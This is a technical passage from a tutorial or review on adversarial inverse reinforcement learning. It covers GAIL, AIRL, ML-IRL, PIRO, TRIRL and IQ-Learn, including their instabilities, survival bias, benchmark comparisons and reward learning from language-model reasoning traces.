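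The comparison with GAIL is less informative than it looks in the table. AIRL's policy could train with the damaged body, unlike GAIL's frozen policy, so the result mainly shows that a reward can be re-optimised. GAN-GCL is the fairer comparison, although it had already failed to learn the original task.

Restricting the reward to states also made imitation worse. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one when the runner's body was unchanged. In ordinary imitation, the state-action version performed about as well as GAIL. The choice is therefore between a reward that produces better imitation and one that is more likely to transfer.

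These experiments are now mostly of historical interest as benchmarks, but the theorem is still useful for understanding what the discriminator can recover. Kang's 2026 account also makes AIRL easier to understand than it was in 2017. At the optimum, $f$ contains only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. With a few possible actions and plenty of data, one could estimate these probabilities by behavioural cloning, then solve the equation for $g$ and $h$ under the same conditions, without playing a game. The game is more attractive when demonstrations are scarce and the learner can interact with the environment. It doesn't help with a fixed set of records such as Harold Zurcher's engine replacements, because AIRL's discriminator needs samples from the current policy, and that policy can't be run on the Madison buses he maintained.

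## Why the game is brittle in practice

The driver's game has a saddle point at $\theta=\log3$ and $p=0.6$, where $p$ is the share of trips on which the learner takes the direct road. A nested method climbs steadily towards it. A method that takes only partial steps may miss it, and the three-route map shows two ways this can happen.

### A policy that doesn't keep up

Suppose the reward player keeps updating $\theta$ while the policy stays where it started, taking each route a third of the time. The gradient is then $0.6-1/3=0.267$ at every step. With the step size of 3 from the earlier table of updates, $\theta$ grows without limit, from 0 to 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and beyond.

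The estimated log-likelihood equals $0.267\,\theta-1.10$, so it improves at every step and gives no sign of a problem. Beyond $\theta=4.12$ it is positive, which is impossible for the logarithm of a probability. After ten steps $\theta$ is 8 and the estimate is 1.03, but the true log-likelihood is −3.20. A soft-Q policy trained on this reward would take the direct road 99.9 per cent of the time.

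Real methods do update the policy, so the error is smaller, but it has the same cause.

### A game without entropy

Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight to zero in nearly all their GAIL experiments. Without entropy, the driver's game is just $\theta\,(0.6-p)$. Its saddle point is at $p=0.6$ and $\theta=0$, the same useless estimate that a perfectly optimal driver gave us. If both players take simultaneous steps of size $\eta$, the updates are

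$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,(0.6-p_t),\qquad p_{t+1}=p_t+\eta\,\theta_t.$$

While the learner takes the direct road too rarely, $\theta$ rises, and a positive $\theta$ pushes $p$ up. When $p$ reaches 0.6, $\theta$ is at its largest, so $p$ overshoots. Then $\theta$ falls, becomes negative and pulls $p$ back below 0.6. With infinitely small steps, the pair $(p, \theta)$ would circle the solution at a constant distance. With finite steps, each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by $1+\eta^2$. At $\eta=0.1$, one lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37 per cent further out.

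If the learner starts at $p=1/3$ and $\theta=0$, $p$ reaches its limit of 1 on the second lap and then keeps swinging between about 0.13 and 1. Its long-run average is exactly 0.6, because $\theta$ would otherwise drift away. A random mixture of all the policies therefore matches the driver, although the latest policy rarely does.

The entropy term adds $\eta\log\frac{1-p}{2p}$ to the policy's update. At $p=0.6$ this is $-\eta\log3$, which exactly cancels the contribution from $\theta=\log3$. If $p$ moves away from 0.6, the term changes by about $-4.2\,\eta\,(p-0.6)$, which damps the movement. At $\eta=0.1$ this damping stops the circling altogether, and close to the solution the error shrinks by 2.6 per cent per step. Much weaker damping would also work, because if we multiply the entropy by $\alpha$, the spiral turns inwards once $\alpha$ exceeds $0.24\,\eta$, or 0.024 here.

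Kang proves that the softmax is the policy player's only best response when the objective includes an entropy term. Without that term, every policy is a best response at $\theta=0$, so the learner need not stay at 0.6.

We can also change the update steps instead of the game. Optimistic mirror descent moves along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which partly accounts for the other player's next move. In the game without entropy, at $\eta=0.1$, this shrinks the distance to the solution by 0.5 per cent per step, whereas plain steps increase it by 0.5 per cent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) used this method for both players in a strengthened version of GAIL. With neural networks, however, we have no formula for how much damping is enough.

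### A discriminator that is too accurate

On the three-route map, the driver and the learner use the same roads, so no discriminator can tell all their trips apart. In tasks with continuous states and actions, the expert's behavior and the learner's may not overlap at all. Suppose an expert always drives at exactly 50 km/h, one learner drives at 49 and another at 20. A sufficiently flexible discriminator identifies both learners with certainty and gives them the same score, although the first is almost right. A small change in speed doesn't change either learner's score, so neither has a gradient to follow.

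The Jensen-Shannon divergence behind GAIL has this problem because it is at its maximum whenever two distributions don't overlap, however close they are. Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*, note that a lack of overlap is common with images, sounds and text, where a small change to the generator can remove it entirely. The Wasserstein distance avoids the problem by measuring how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is 1 km/h for the first learner and 30 km/h for the second.

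Most implementations keep GAIL's objective but restrict the discriminator. A gradient penalty discourages its output from changing too steeply with its input, and spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can amplify its input. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which makes the demonstrations harder to memorise.

### Rewards and samples that go out of date

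GAIL's reward quickly goes out of date because it depends on the current learner. While the learner splits its trips evenly, the ordinary discriminator's log-odds are 0.59 for the direct road and −0.51 for each side street. A learner that fully optimised this reward without an entropy term would take the direct road every time. For that new policy, the correct log-odds are −0.51 for the direct road and infinite for the side streets, because the learner never uses them. A single policy update has reversed which routes have the higher reward. GAIL therefore limits the size of each policy step, but it then needs many more steps.

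Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL could need as many as 25 million environment steps, even when 200 expert state-action pairs were enough demonstration data. They cut the number of steps by a factor of about 10 on average by reusing old experience from a replay buffer. A reward stored with an old transition would be out of date, so they recompute it with the latest discriminator each time they sample the transition.

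The buffer also contains the behaviour of old policies. Importance weights can in principle correct for this, as in guided cost learning, but they can vary wildly. The weight of a trajectory is a product over its steps, so if each factor is 10 per cent too high, the weight of a 100-step trajectory is too high by a factor of about 14,000. Weights for single state-action pairs avoid the product but require an estimate of how often each policy visits each pair. Kostrikov and colleagues omitted the weights and found that the algorithm still worked well.

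Training the discriminator on a buffer that includes old trips replaces variance with bias. Suppose the driver's learner has reached $p=0.6$, but half of the trips in its buffer date from when $p$ was 1/3. Direct trips then make up 47 per cent of the buffer, so the discriminator still scores the direct road 0.54 higher than a side street, and the learner overshoots. The bias fades if the policy settles and new trips gradually outnumber the old ones.

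### Rewards in places no one has visited

The discriminator trains only on states that the expert or the learner has visited, so its output on other states is unreliable. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the problem with a tree in which every junction has two branches and the expert always turns left. The learned reward can always place a false bonus of 1 on a random endpoint. No demonstration contradicts the bonus, and the learner can disprove it only by visiting that endpoint. A tree with 20 junctions on each path has over a million endpoints, and after the learner has corrected one bonus, the next reward can contain another.

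More generally, Swamy and colleagues argue that imitation should be easier than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the demonstrations already show where a good policy goes. IRL instead makes the learner solve a series of reinforcement learning problems and explore from scratch in each one. They prove that in the worst case, standard algorithms need on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ interactions to find a policy whose value is within half the maximum value of the expert's, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $T$ the number of steps. With two actions and 50 steps, that is about $10^{15}$ interactions.

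One remedy is to start the learner from states in the demonstrations, so that it doesn't have to find them by exploring. The number of interactions per round then grows only as $T^3|\mathcal{A}|^2/\epsilon^2$ for a tolerance $\epsilon$. But the learner gets less practice at recovering from its own early mistakes. With an average error of $\epsilon$ per step, it can lose up to $\epsilon T^2$ in total, compared with $\epsilon T$ for ordinary IRL. For $\epsilon=0.001$ and 100 steps, these bounds are 10 and 0.1.

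Swamy and colleagues therefore mixed the two kinds of start and compared the result with their strengthened GAIL on five simulated tasks, using 25 demonstrations. The mixture found good policies significantly faster on four of them. Starting from the expert's states every time worked best in mazes, where exploration is hard, and doing so half the time worked best for running robots. The method needs to be able to start from any state, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real car.

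### Rewards for staying alive

Many simulated tasks can end early, for instance when a walking robot falls over or an arm reaches its target. Implementations usually give no reward after the end, so the sign of the learned reward matters. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, so extending an episode never lowers its total reward. A common alternative, $\log D$, is never positive, which encourages the policy to end the episode quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues describe this as survival bias.

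In one example, the expert goes from a start to a halfway point and then to the goal. The learner goes back from the halfway point to the start once before reaching the goal. The best discriminator outputs 1/2 for the step from the start, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back, which gives rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, the expert's route has a return of 1.78 and the learner's has a return of 2.44. The learner's route has the higher return unless $\gamma$ is below about 0.73.

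On tasks that mostly require staying upright, the same bias makes a poor method look good. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input, so the reward was constant and used no demonstrations. A policy trained on this reward scored around 1,000 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. That was about a third of the expert's score and higher than the score from behavioural cloning.

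AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the untrained policy from the expert, so most rewards are negative. In a walking task where falling ends the episode, the learner may then get a higher return by falling immediately than by trying to walk.

Kostrikov and colleagues removed the bias by treating the end of an episode as a state that the learner never leaves, with its own learned reward. If the expert finishes quickly, much of each demonstration is spent in this end state, so the learner earns reward for finishing too. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible. Given 600 human demonstrations, the arm failed completely with GAIL's reward and no end state, but learned the task quickly with the end state.

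### Half a million agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, measured how much these problems and their remedies matter. They combined more than 50 design choices at random and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, five with walking or running robots and five with a robot hand that had to turn a pen, open a door or swing a hammer. Each task had 11 demonstrations, thinned to every twentieth state-action pair. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score one could expect from 13 random settings of everything else.

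The results confirmed the survival bias. On the tasks that could end early, GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives without a learned end state. Adding one removed this advantage, so much of it had come from the bias rather than from imitation.

Regularising the discriminator mattered less than earlier work had suggested. On the four easiest tasks, agents performed excellently without explicit regularisation. On harder tasks it helped, and spectral normalisation worked best overall, although dropout and weight decay came close. Without explicit regularisation, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, which suggests that slow training itself acts as a regulariser.

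Rescaling the inputs often mattered more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. Starting from a cloned policy gave little lasting benefit because the first updates came from untrained networks and soon made the policy worse. Adding expert data to the policy's replay buffer also helped very little in this study, whereas *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that it made training much faster on four tasks.

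AIRL's reward worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, while GAIL's worked best with human ones. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is because people could stop when they considered the task done, but the agent had to continue for 200 steps and so couldn't match the human data exactly. AIRL's reward corresponds to a KL divergence that is infinite if the agent visits a state the expert never does, whereas the penalty behind GAIL's reward is bounded. The explanation is tentative because the human data covered only two tasks, but the result is a reason to distrust rankings based only on synthetic experts.

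*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) automatically tuned a range of methods in a single setup. Its main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods.

### Searching for a better reward

Instead of handicapping the discriminator, one can change how its output becomes a reward. GAIL and AIRL use formulas derived from divergences. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, propose new formulas by combining and modifying old ones. For each of 200 candidates, they trained a policy on a miniature version of the video game Space Invaders and measured the Wasserstein distance between its behaviour and the expert's. The search took three hours. If $x$ is the discriminator's log-odds that a state-action pair came from the expert, the best formula was

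$$r(x)=\frac{\tanh(x)+1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Compared with GAIL, it reduced the distance to the expert by 20 per cent and raised the score by 12.5 per cent. It also did better than the older formulas on two other miniature games and on most measures across five simulated robots, although AIRL had a slightly higher median on the robots.

The new reward always lies between 0 and 1 and falls almost to zero for behaviour clearly unlike the expert's. At $x=-2$, which Chirra and colleagues associate with nearly random play, GAIL's reward is still 18 per cent of its value at $x=0$, while the new reward is under 1 per cent of its own value at $x=0$. They argue that rewarding poor behaviour makes GAIL's training signal noisy.

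The new formula's advantage depends on the rest of the setup. On the three miniature games, it beat GAIL under three methods of constraining the discriminator but lost under a fourth and with no constraint. On a scale where 1 is the expert's score, it averaged 0.80 to GAIL's 0.32 with spectral normalisation, and 0.80 to GAIL's 0.85 with no constraint. The formula also has a survival bias, because its reward is never negative and the miniature games had no fixed length. This bias may explain part of its lead over AIRL on those games, but not its lead over GAIL, whose reward is also positive.

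### Learning from reasoning traces

In the language-model version of the game, a state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The transitions are therefore known and deterministic, but there are too many possible texts to run a backward pass over all of them.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on worked solutions from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU-Pro (harder questions from many subjects) and MedReason (medical questions). The discriminator was a second language model, and its log-odds served as the reward. It scored only the last token in the sparse version, every fifteenth token in the interval version and every token in the dense version.

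If every expert solution is labelled good and every model solution bad, the discriminator can tell them apart by writing style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore labelled a model's solution good if its final answer matched the expert's. They also added corrupted expert solutions to the bad examples, so that the expert's style no longer reliably indicated a good solution.

To keep training stable, the discriminator was trained alone for 250 steps, then updated three times for every policy update. A replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches was also kept, and extreme rewards were clipped. The policy update compared eight solutions to the same question and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

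The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. Supervised fine-tuning, the baseline, is behavioural cloning of the expert's text. The last column is for models rewarded directly for correct answers.

| Task and model | Fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
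| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |

On MedReason, the sparse reward gained about 2 points over fine-tuning with both Qwen models and lost about 2 with Llama. Overall it beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, but only the gains on GSM8K are clearly larger than the margins of error.

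The dense reward gives the most detailed feedback but is the least stable. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens, which add noise to the policy's reward. In some runs the learned reward rose and the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50 per cent, the usual signs of success, but the model answered no more questions correctly. They kept the version of each model that answered the most validation questions correctly, which protects the results from a late collapse. Without known answers to check against, one would need another way to decide when to stop training.

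In the ablations, clipping made little difference. A small Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K was between 52 and 58 per cent for every clipping range, and 58 per cent without clipping. The answer comparison had a much larger effect, raising a small Qwen model's accuracy from 31 to 56 per cent. Corrupting the expert solutions hardly changed this accuracy but made the reward better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The clipping tests kept the replay buffer and the extra discriminator updates fixed, so they do not show how much either contributes.

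Much of the improvement over fine-tuning that Fanconi and colleagues report may come from marking answers rather than from inferring what good reasoning looks like. They describe their method as needing no external verifier, but when the expert's final answer is correct, agreement with it is almost the same as a correct answer.

The reward could still rank finished solutions, even when it had failed as a training signal. When each model wrote 16 solutions and the reward picked one, accuracy improved in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the dense Qwen2.5-7B model that had collapsed to 38.4 per cent on GSM8K. The reward could also help locate errors. After the experimenters inserted a mistake into a correct solution, the sharpest drop in the interval reward was within seven tokens of the mistake 66 to 86 per cent of the time, 13 to 30 points above chance.

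Several papers from 2026 combine the discriminator with a more dependable training signal. *Right in the Right Way* adds a reward for resembling human demonstrations to a reward for verifiably correct answers, because much of a text's quality doesn't depend on correctness. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* pairs the discriminator's reward with a term that trains the learner directly on the teacher's actions.

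*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) limits the discriminator to named properties of a response so that people can inspect the reward, and refits the discriminator as the policy changes. According to the paper, this does not prevent over-optimisation, in which a policy raises its score without getting better. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) instead learns a reward from reference answers, without a verifier or expert reasoning.

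### The case for the game

Researchers tolerate these problems because the game needs little information. GAIL requires only demonstrations and the ability to try out a policy, not transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust give this as a reason adversarial methods scale. They also describe the discriminator as choosing the best features to match, so the researcher doesn't have to.

Kaji and colleagues made this idea precise for economic models that are easy to simulate but whose likelihood is hard to compute. Economists usually fit such models by choosing a few averages, called moments, and adjusting the parameters until the simulated averages match the real ones. Kaji and colleagues instead choose the parameters that make it hardest for a discriminator to tell simulated data from real data. If the discriminator is a logistic regression and there is enough data, this is equivalent to matching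 moments with the best possible weights. For the driver, using a logistic discriminator whose only input is whether a trip took the direct road would amount to matching the 60 per cent share. With a sufficiently rich discriminator and a correct model, the estimates become as precise as maximum likelihood, as long as the simulated sample is much larger than the real one.

They tested this by estimating the centre of a bell-shaped distribution from 200 observations. Matching 11 moments in the usual way gave a standard error eight times that of maximum likelihood, because the many weights were badly estimated. A discriminator with the same 11 inputs gave a standard error three times that of maximum likelihood, and one with seven inputs was as precise as maximum likelihood. They then applied the method to the savings of elderly Americans and found that the wish to leave a bequest was an important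 reason to save at all levels of wealth.

This is a good argument for using discriminators but a weaker one for GAIL's training procedure. Kaji and colleagues train the discriminator fully for each trial value of the parameters, and they reuse the same random draws so that the objective changes smoothly. Economic data also have few enough dimensions that real and simulated samples usually overlap. Their method therefore avoids both a discriminator that lags behind the current parameters and one that is too accurate, but it requires a nested loop.

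For robots, the best evidence is that tuned versions work. Orsini and colleagues took the best value of each design choice and got very competitive results with almost the same settings on all ten tasks. On a set of difficult mazes, Swamy and colleagues reported the highest scores they knew of for any method that used no reward information.

But Orsini and colleagues chose their settings by measuring performance on the true reward, which someone using IRL doesn't have. Chirra and colleagues avoided this in their search by scoring each candidate on its distance from the demonstrations. This allows tuning without a known reward, but a policy can be close to a handful of demonstrations and still go wrong in situations that none of them covers.

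## Methods that shorten or avoid the inner loop

The smallest change to a nested algorithm is to stop the inner loop after one round. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues did this in 2022 with maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL), and *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) describes it more fully.

### One policy step per reward step

Each iteration of ML-IRL has three steps:

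1. Estimate the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Replace the policy with the softmax of those values.
3. Run the new policy for one trajectory, draw one demonstration, and use the two to take a step along the likelihood gradient.

If the Q-values are exact, the first two steps are one round of Newton's method, which economists use in Rust's inner loop. One round is often enough because the reward has changed so little since the previous round. For example, the reward for keeping a worn engine might rise from 1.45 to 1.55 for the manager who replaces half of the worn engines. Starting from the old policy, one round raises the probability of keeping one from 50 to 53.32 per cent, compared with the exact answer of 53.36 per cent.

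The method relies on the policy moving faster than the reward. Under a fixed reward, repeated policy steps approach the soft-Q policy geometrically, so the policy stays close to the soft-Q policy as the reward changes if the reward steps are small enough. Zeng and colleagues make the reward step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ for a run of $K$ iterations. They prove that the policy's average distance from the soft-Q policy and the average squared gradient both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$.

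ML-IRL is closer to adversarial methods than its usual label, "non-adversarial", suggests. It looks for the same saddle point as the game between reward and policy, and it also takes partial steps. It adds the rule about the relative speeds of the reward and policy updates, and it keeps the entropy term that stabilizes the game.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Rewards must be bounded and vary smoothly with their parameters, and the influence of the starting state must fade quickly under every policy. The estimated Q-values must also be close to the true ones for every state and action, because any error in them remains in the final bound. A neural network trained on only part of the state space isn't guaranteed to be that accurate. The learner must also know the transition probabilities or be able to try out policies.

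Zeng and colleagues also bound the error from having few demonstrations. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, it takes about 18,400 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the estimated log-likelihood is within 1 of the true one. With one demonstration the bound is 136, which is more than the maximum discounted sum of rewards, 100, so this guarantee doesn't explain the good results with single demonstrations below.

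Zhang and colleagues removed the assumption about accurate Q-values in their 2025 analysis of very wide networks. One of their algorithms makes two Q-updates before the first reward step, three before the second, and so on, so the estimates improve as training goes on. The other makes a single Q-update before each reward step, but this doesn't lower the bound on the total number of Q-updates. The first algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ reward steps, and since its total number of Q-updates grows with the square of that, it makes about $1/\epsilon^8$ Q-updates. The second needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^8$ reward steps and the same number of Q-updates.

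The experiments used a simpler method, with networks of two 64-unit layers and ten episodes of ordinary reinforcement learning before each reward step. With one demonstration per task, it reached 83 per cent of the expert's score on the simulated ant (GAIL reached 19), 91 on Hopper (GAIL 77), 97 on Walker (GAIL 19) and over 99 on Half-Cheetah (GAIL 64). These are averages over only three runs, and the networks were much narrower than those in the theorem.

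### A guarantee for each reward step

ML-IRL's guarantee applies to averages over a whole run, so a single reward step can still make the fit worse. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) wanted a rule under which the likelihood never falls. They call their theoretical method TRRO and its practical version PIRO.

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the soft-Q policy for the current reward. If we change the reward but keep this policy, we can estimate the new log-likelihood without planning:

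$$\ell_{\text{old}}(r) = J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi_{\text{old}})-H_{\text{causal}}(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

As with any out-of-date policy, the estimate can be too high but never too low. For the driver, start at $\theta=0$ with an even split among the routes. At $\theta=0.1$ the estimate is too high by 0.0011, and at $\theta=0.2$ by 0.0045. Chen and colleagues turn it into a lower bound by subtracting a penalty:

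$$\ell(r)\;\ge\;\ell_{\text{old}}(r)-C\max_{s,a}\big|r(s,a)-r_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big|,$$

$$C=\frac{|\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^4}\Big[(1+\gamma)(2-\gamma)\log|\mathcal A|+(5-\gamma)R+2(1-\gamma)^2\Big].$$

Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R$ the largest absolute reward. At the old reward, the right-hand side equals the true log-likelihood, so any new reward that raises the right-hand side also raises the likelihood. TRRO picks the reward that maximises the right-hand side, solves for the new policy exactly, and repeats.

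With $\gamma=0.99$, four actions and rewards bounded by 1, $C$ is about 2.7 billion. Changing every reward by at most $x$ can raise the estimate by at most $2x/(1-\gamma)=200x$, while the penalty can reach $2.7$ billion times $x$, so the best choice is to leave the reward unchanged. This holds at any discount factor above zero, because $C$ is always larger than $2/(1-\gamma)$. Taken literally, TRRO would never update the reward, and its guarantee that the likelihood never falls would hold trivially. Chen and colleagues mention in a footnote that the bound can peak at the old reward, and say that $C$ is often too large and makes the updates excessively small.

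The penalty's shape is as much a problem as its size. In the driver's case, doubling the step quadrupled the error, so a penalty on the squared change would have allowed small steps. TRPO, which inspired the method, has such a penalty, because the KL divergence between two similar policies grows with the square of their difference.

PIRO replaces $C$ with an adjustable weight. It raises the weight when the last update changed the reward by much more than a target amount, and lowers it when the change was much smaller than the target. PIRO measures the change by the square root of the summed squares over sampled state-action pairs, because the maximum is hard to differentiate. Instead of solving exactly, it takes several reward steps and several rounds of soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy reinforcement learning algorithm. The guarantee does not cover this version, but it is a sensible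 way to keep the reward from changing faster than the policy can adapt.

### One demonstration per task

Chen and colleagues tested PIRO against twelve other methods with a single demonstration per task, except for a robot hand that turns a pen, which had ten. These are average scores over five runs:

| Task | Expert | GAIL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
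| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 4,158 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Small ant maze | 35.6 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| Medium ant maze | 26.9 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Large ant maze | 11.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Hand with pen | 1,063 | −9 | −752 | −251 | 254 |

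GAIL had the best score on Hopper and did fairly well on Walker2d, but it failed on Ant and Humanoid. Even behavioural cloning, which scored 1,632, beat it on Ant. Survival bias does not fully explain the difference, since Hopper and Humanoid both end the episode when the robot falls.

ML-IRL already achieved most of PIRO's improvement over GAIL on Ant, Humanoid and Half-Cheetah. PIRO outperformed ML-IRL by 1 to 18 per cent on the five running and walking tasks. It scored several times higher than ML-IRL in the mazes, though its scores fluctuated during training and it fell well short of the expert in the medium maze.

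PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, ML-IRL 93 to 166, IQ-Learn 7 to 57 and GAIL 3 to 14. The methods do different amounts of work per iteration, so these figures don't show total training time. Chen and colleagues argue that PIRO makes up for its slow iterations by converging sooner. They also note that PIRO is only as stable as the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it, and that it needs fresh trajectories from the current policy, which may be hard to collect.

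Results for the competing methods are hard to reproduce. GAIL scored 4,158 on Walker2d here but 1,023 on the same kind of task in tests by Zhang and colleagues, also with one demonstration. On Ant, f-IRL, which matches how often the expert visits each state, scored 980 here and 4,854 in their tests. Both groups found that alternating policy and likelihood steps worked well, and that agreement deserves more weight than either group's comparison of its own method with competing ones.

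### Shrinking the reward step to fit the policy

PIRO tries to limit changes in the reward so that the policy can keep up. TRIRL, introduced in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026), instead takes a limited policy step and then finds the reward for which the new policy is exactly optimal.

Suppose $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the soft-Q policy for $r_{\text{old}}$, and we propose a new reward $\tilde r$. A trust-region update maximises reward plus entropy while limiting the KL divergence from the old policy. Let $\eta\ge0$ be the multiplier for that limit. At each step, the objective averages

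$$\tilde r-\log\pi-\eta\,(\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{old}})=(1+\eta)\left[\frac{\tilde r+\eta\log\pi_{\text{old}}}{1+\eta}-\log\pi\right].$$

The bracket is the ordinary soft-Q objective with a different reward. Moreover, $\log\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the log-policy reward, which differs from $r_{\text{old}}$ only by shaping. The trust-region policy is therefore exactly the soft-Q policy for

$$r_{\text{new}}=r_{\text{old}}+\frac{\tilde r-r_{\text{old}}}{1+\eta}.$$

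If the proposed reward step had size $\epsilon$, the corrected one has size $\epsilon/(1+\eta)$ in the same direction.

In the driver example, suppose the learner starts with an even split and $\theta=0$, and we propose $\theta=1.6$. The soft-Q policy for that reward would take the direct road 71 per cent of the time. If the trust region stops the learner at 53 per cent, which corresponds to $\eta=1$, we set $\theta$ to 0.8. The resulting policy fully solves the inner problem for $\theta=0.8$, although we never solved it for the proposed $\theta=1.6$.

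The direction of the step comes from a discriminator:

$$\tilde r=(1-\epsilon)\,r_{\text{old}}+\epsilon\,\beta\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_{\pi_{\text{old}}}}.$$

GAIL's reward signal vanishes when the learner matches the expert. TRIRL's reward remains because it adds a small part of each discriminator to a running total. With exact density ratios, each round reduces the KL divergence between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of matching relative to entropy, and a finite $\beta$ leaves a small bias. With $\beta=10$, the driver's $\theta$ would settle at 1.00 instead of 1.10.

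Diwan and colleagues say that TRIRL, unlike GAIL, always benefits from a more accurate discriminator. This is true of the update rule as long as the expert's and learner's distributions overlap. Where they don't, the true log-ratio is infinite, and the result depends on what the discriminator network outputs there.

Keeping every past discriminator would take too much memory, so TRIRL stores the most recent ones and fits a single network to the sum of the rest, whose weight fades with each update. The version that usually worked best also departs from the theory by enforcing the trust region separately in every state, then using the largest multiplier for the whole reward. This makes the correction more conservative. A version closer to the theorem often beat the older methods too, but did poorly on harder tasks such as controlling the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot.

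The tests covered five standard simulated bodies, a four-legged Unitree robot, and walking and running on the G1. Most tasks had 30 demonstrations from a trained agent. The G1 tasks used motion capture, which records states but no actions. Over 20 runs per task, TRIRL's interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, was 2.4 times that of the leading imitation methods. GAIL with the same trust-region policy updates and TRIRL without the reward correction both did much worse, so the gain doesn't come from the policy updates alone.

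A better test of the reward is to discard the policy and train a new one from the reward. Diwan and colleagues ran this test on TRIRL and AIRL, in the original environment and in altered ones, and compared their normalised scores (higher is better).

| Task | Method | Original training | New policy, same environment | New policy, altered environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | TRIRL | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 (maze flipped) |
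| | AIRL | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Ant | TRIRL | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 (two legs disabled) |
| | AIRL | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Half-Cheetah | TRIRL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 (wind), 0.30 (Mars gravity) |
| | AIRL | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 (wind), −0.10 (Mars gravity) |
| Hopper | TRIRL | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| | AIRL | 0.68 | 0.12 | – |

TRIRL's rewards are clearly more reusable. AIRL trained a better Hopper policy, but its reward was nearly useless for training a new one. TRIRL still lost about a third of its score when a new ant learned from the same reward, and it did badly under Martian gravity. The transfer tests also restricted the reward to a linear function of learned features, which may explain some of the success. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that shaping remains possible, and they warn that a loose trust region can prevent convergence and a tight one can make training far too slow.

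### Learning Q-values instead of a reward

In 2021 Divyansh Garg and colleagues removed the alternation altogether with IQ-Learn, short for inverse soft-Q learning. Planning is hard because it goes from a reward to Q-values. Going back is easy, since the soft Bellman equation gives

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V_Q(s')\mid s,a\big],\qquad V_Q(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a).$$

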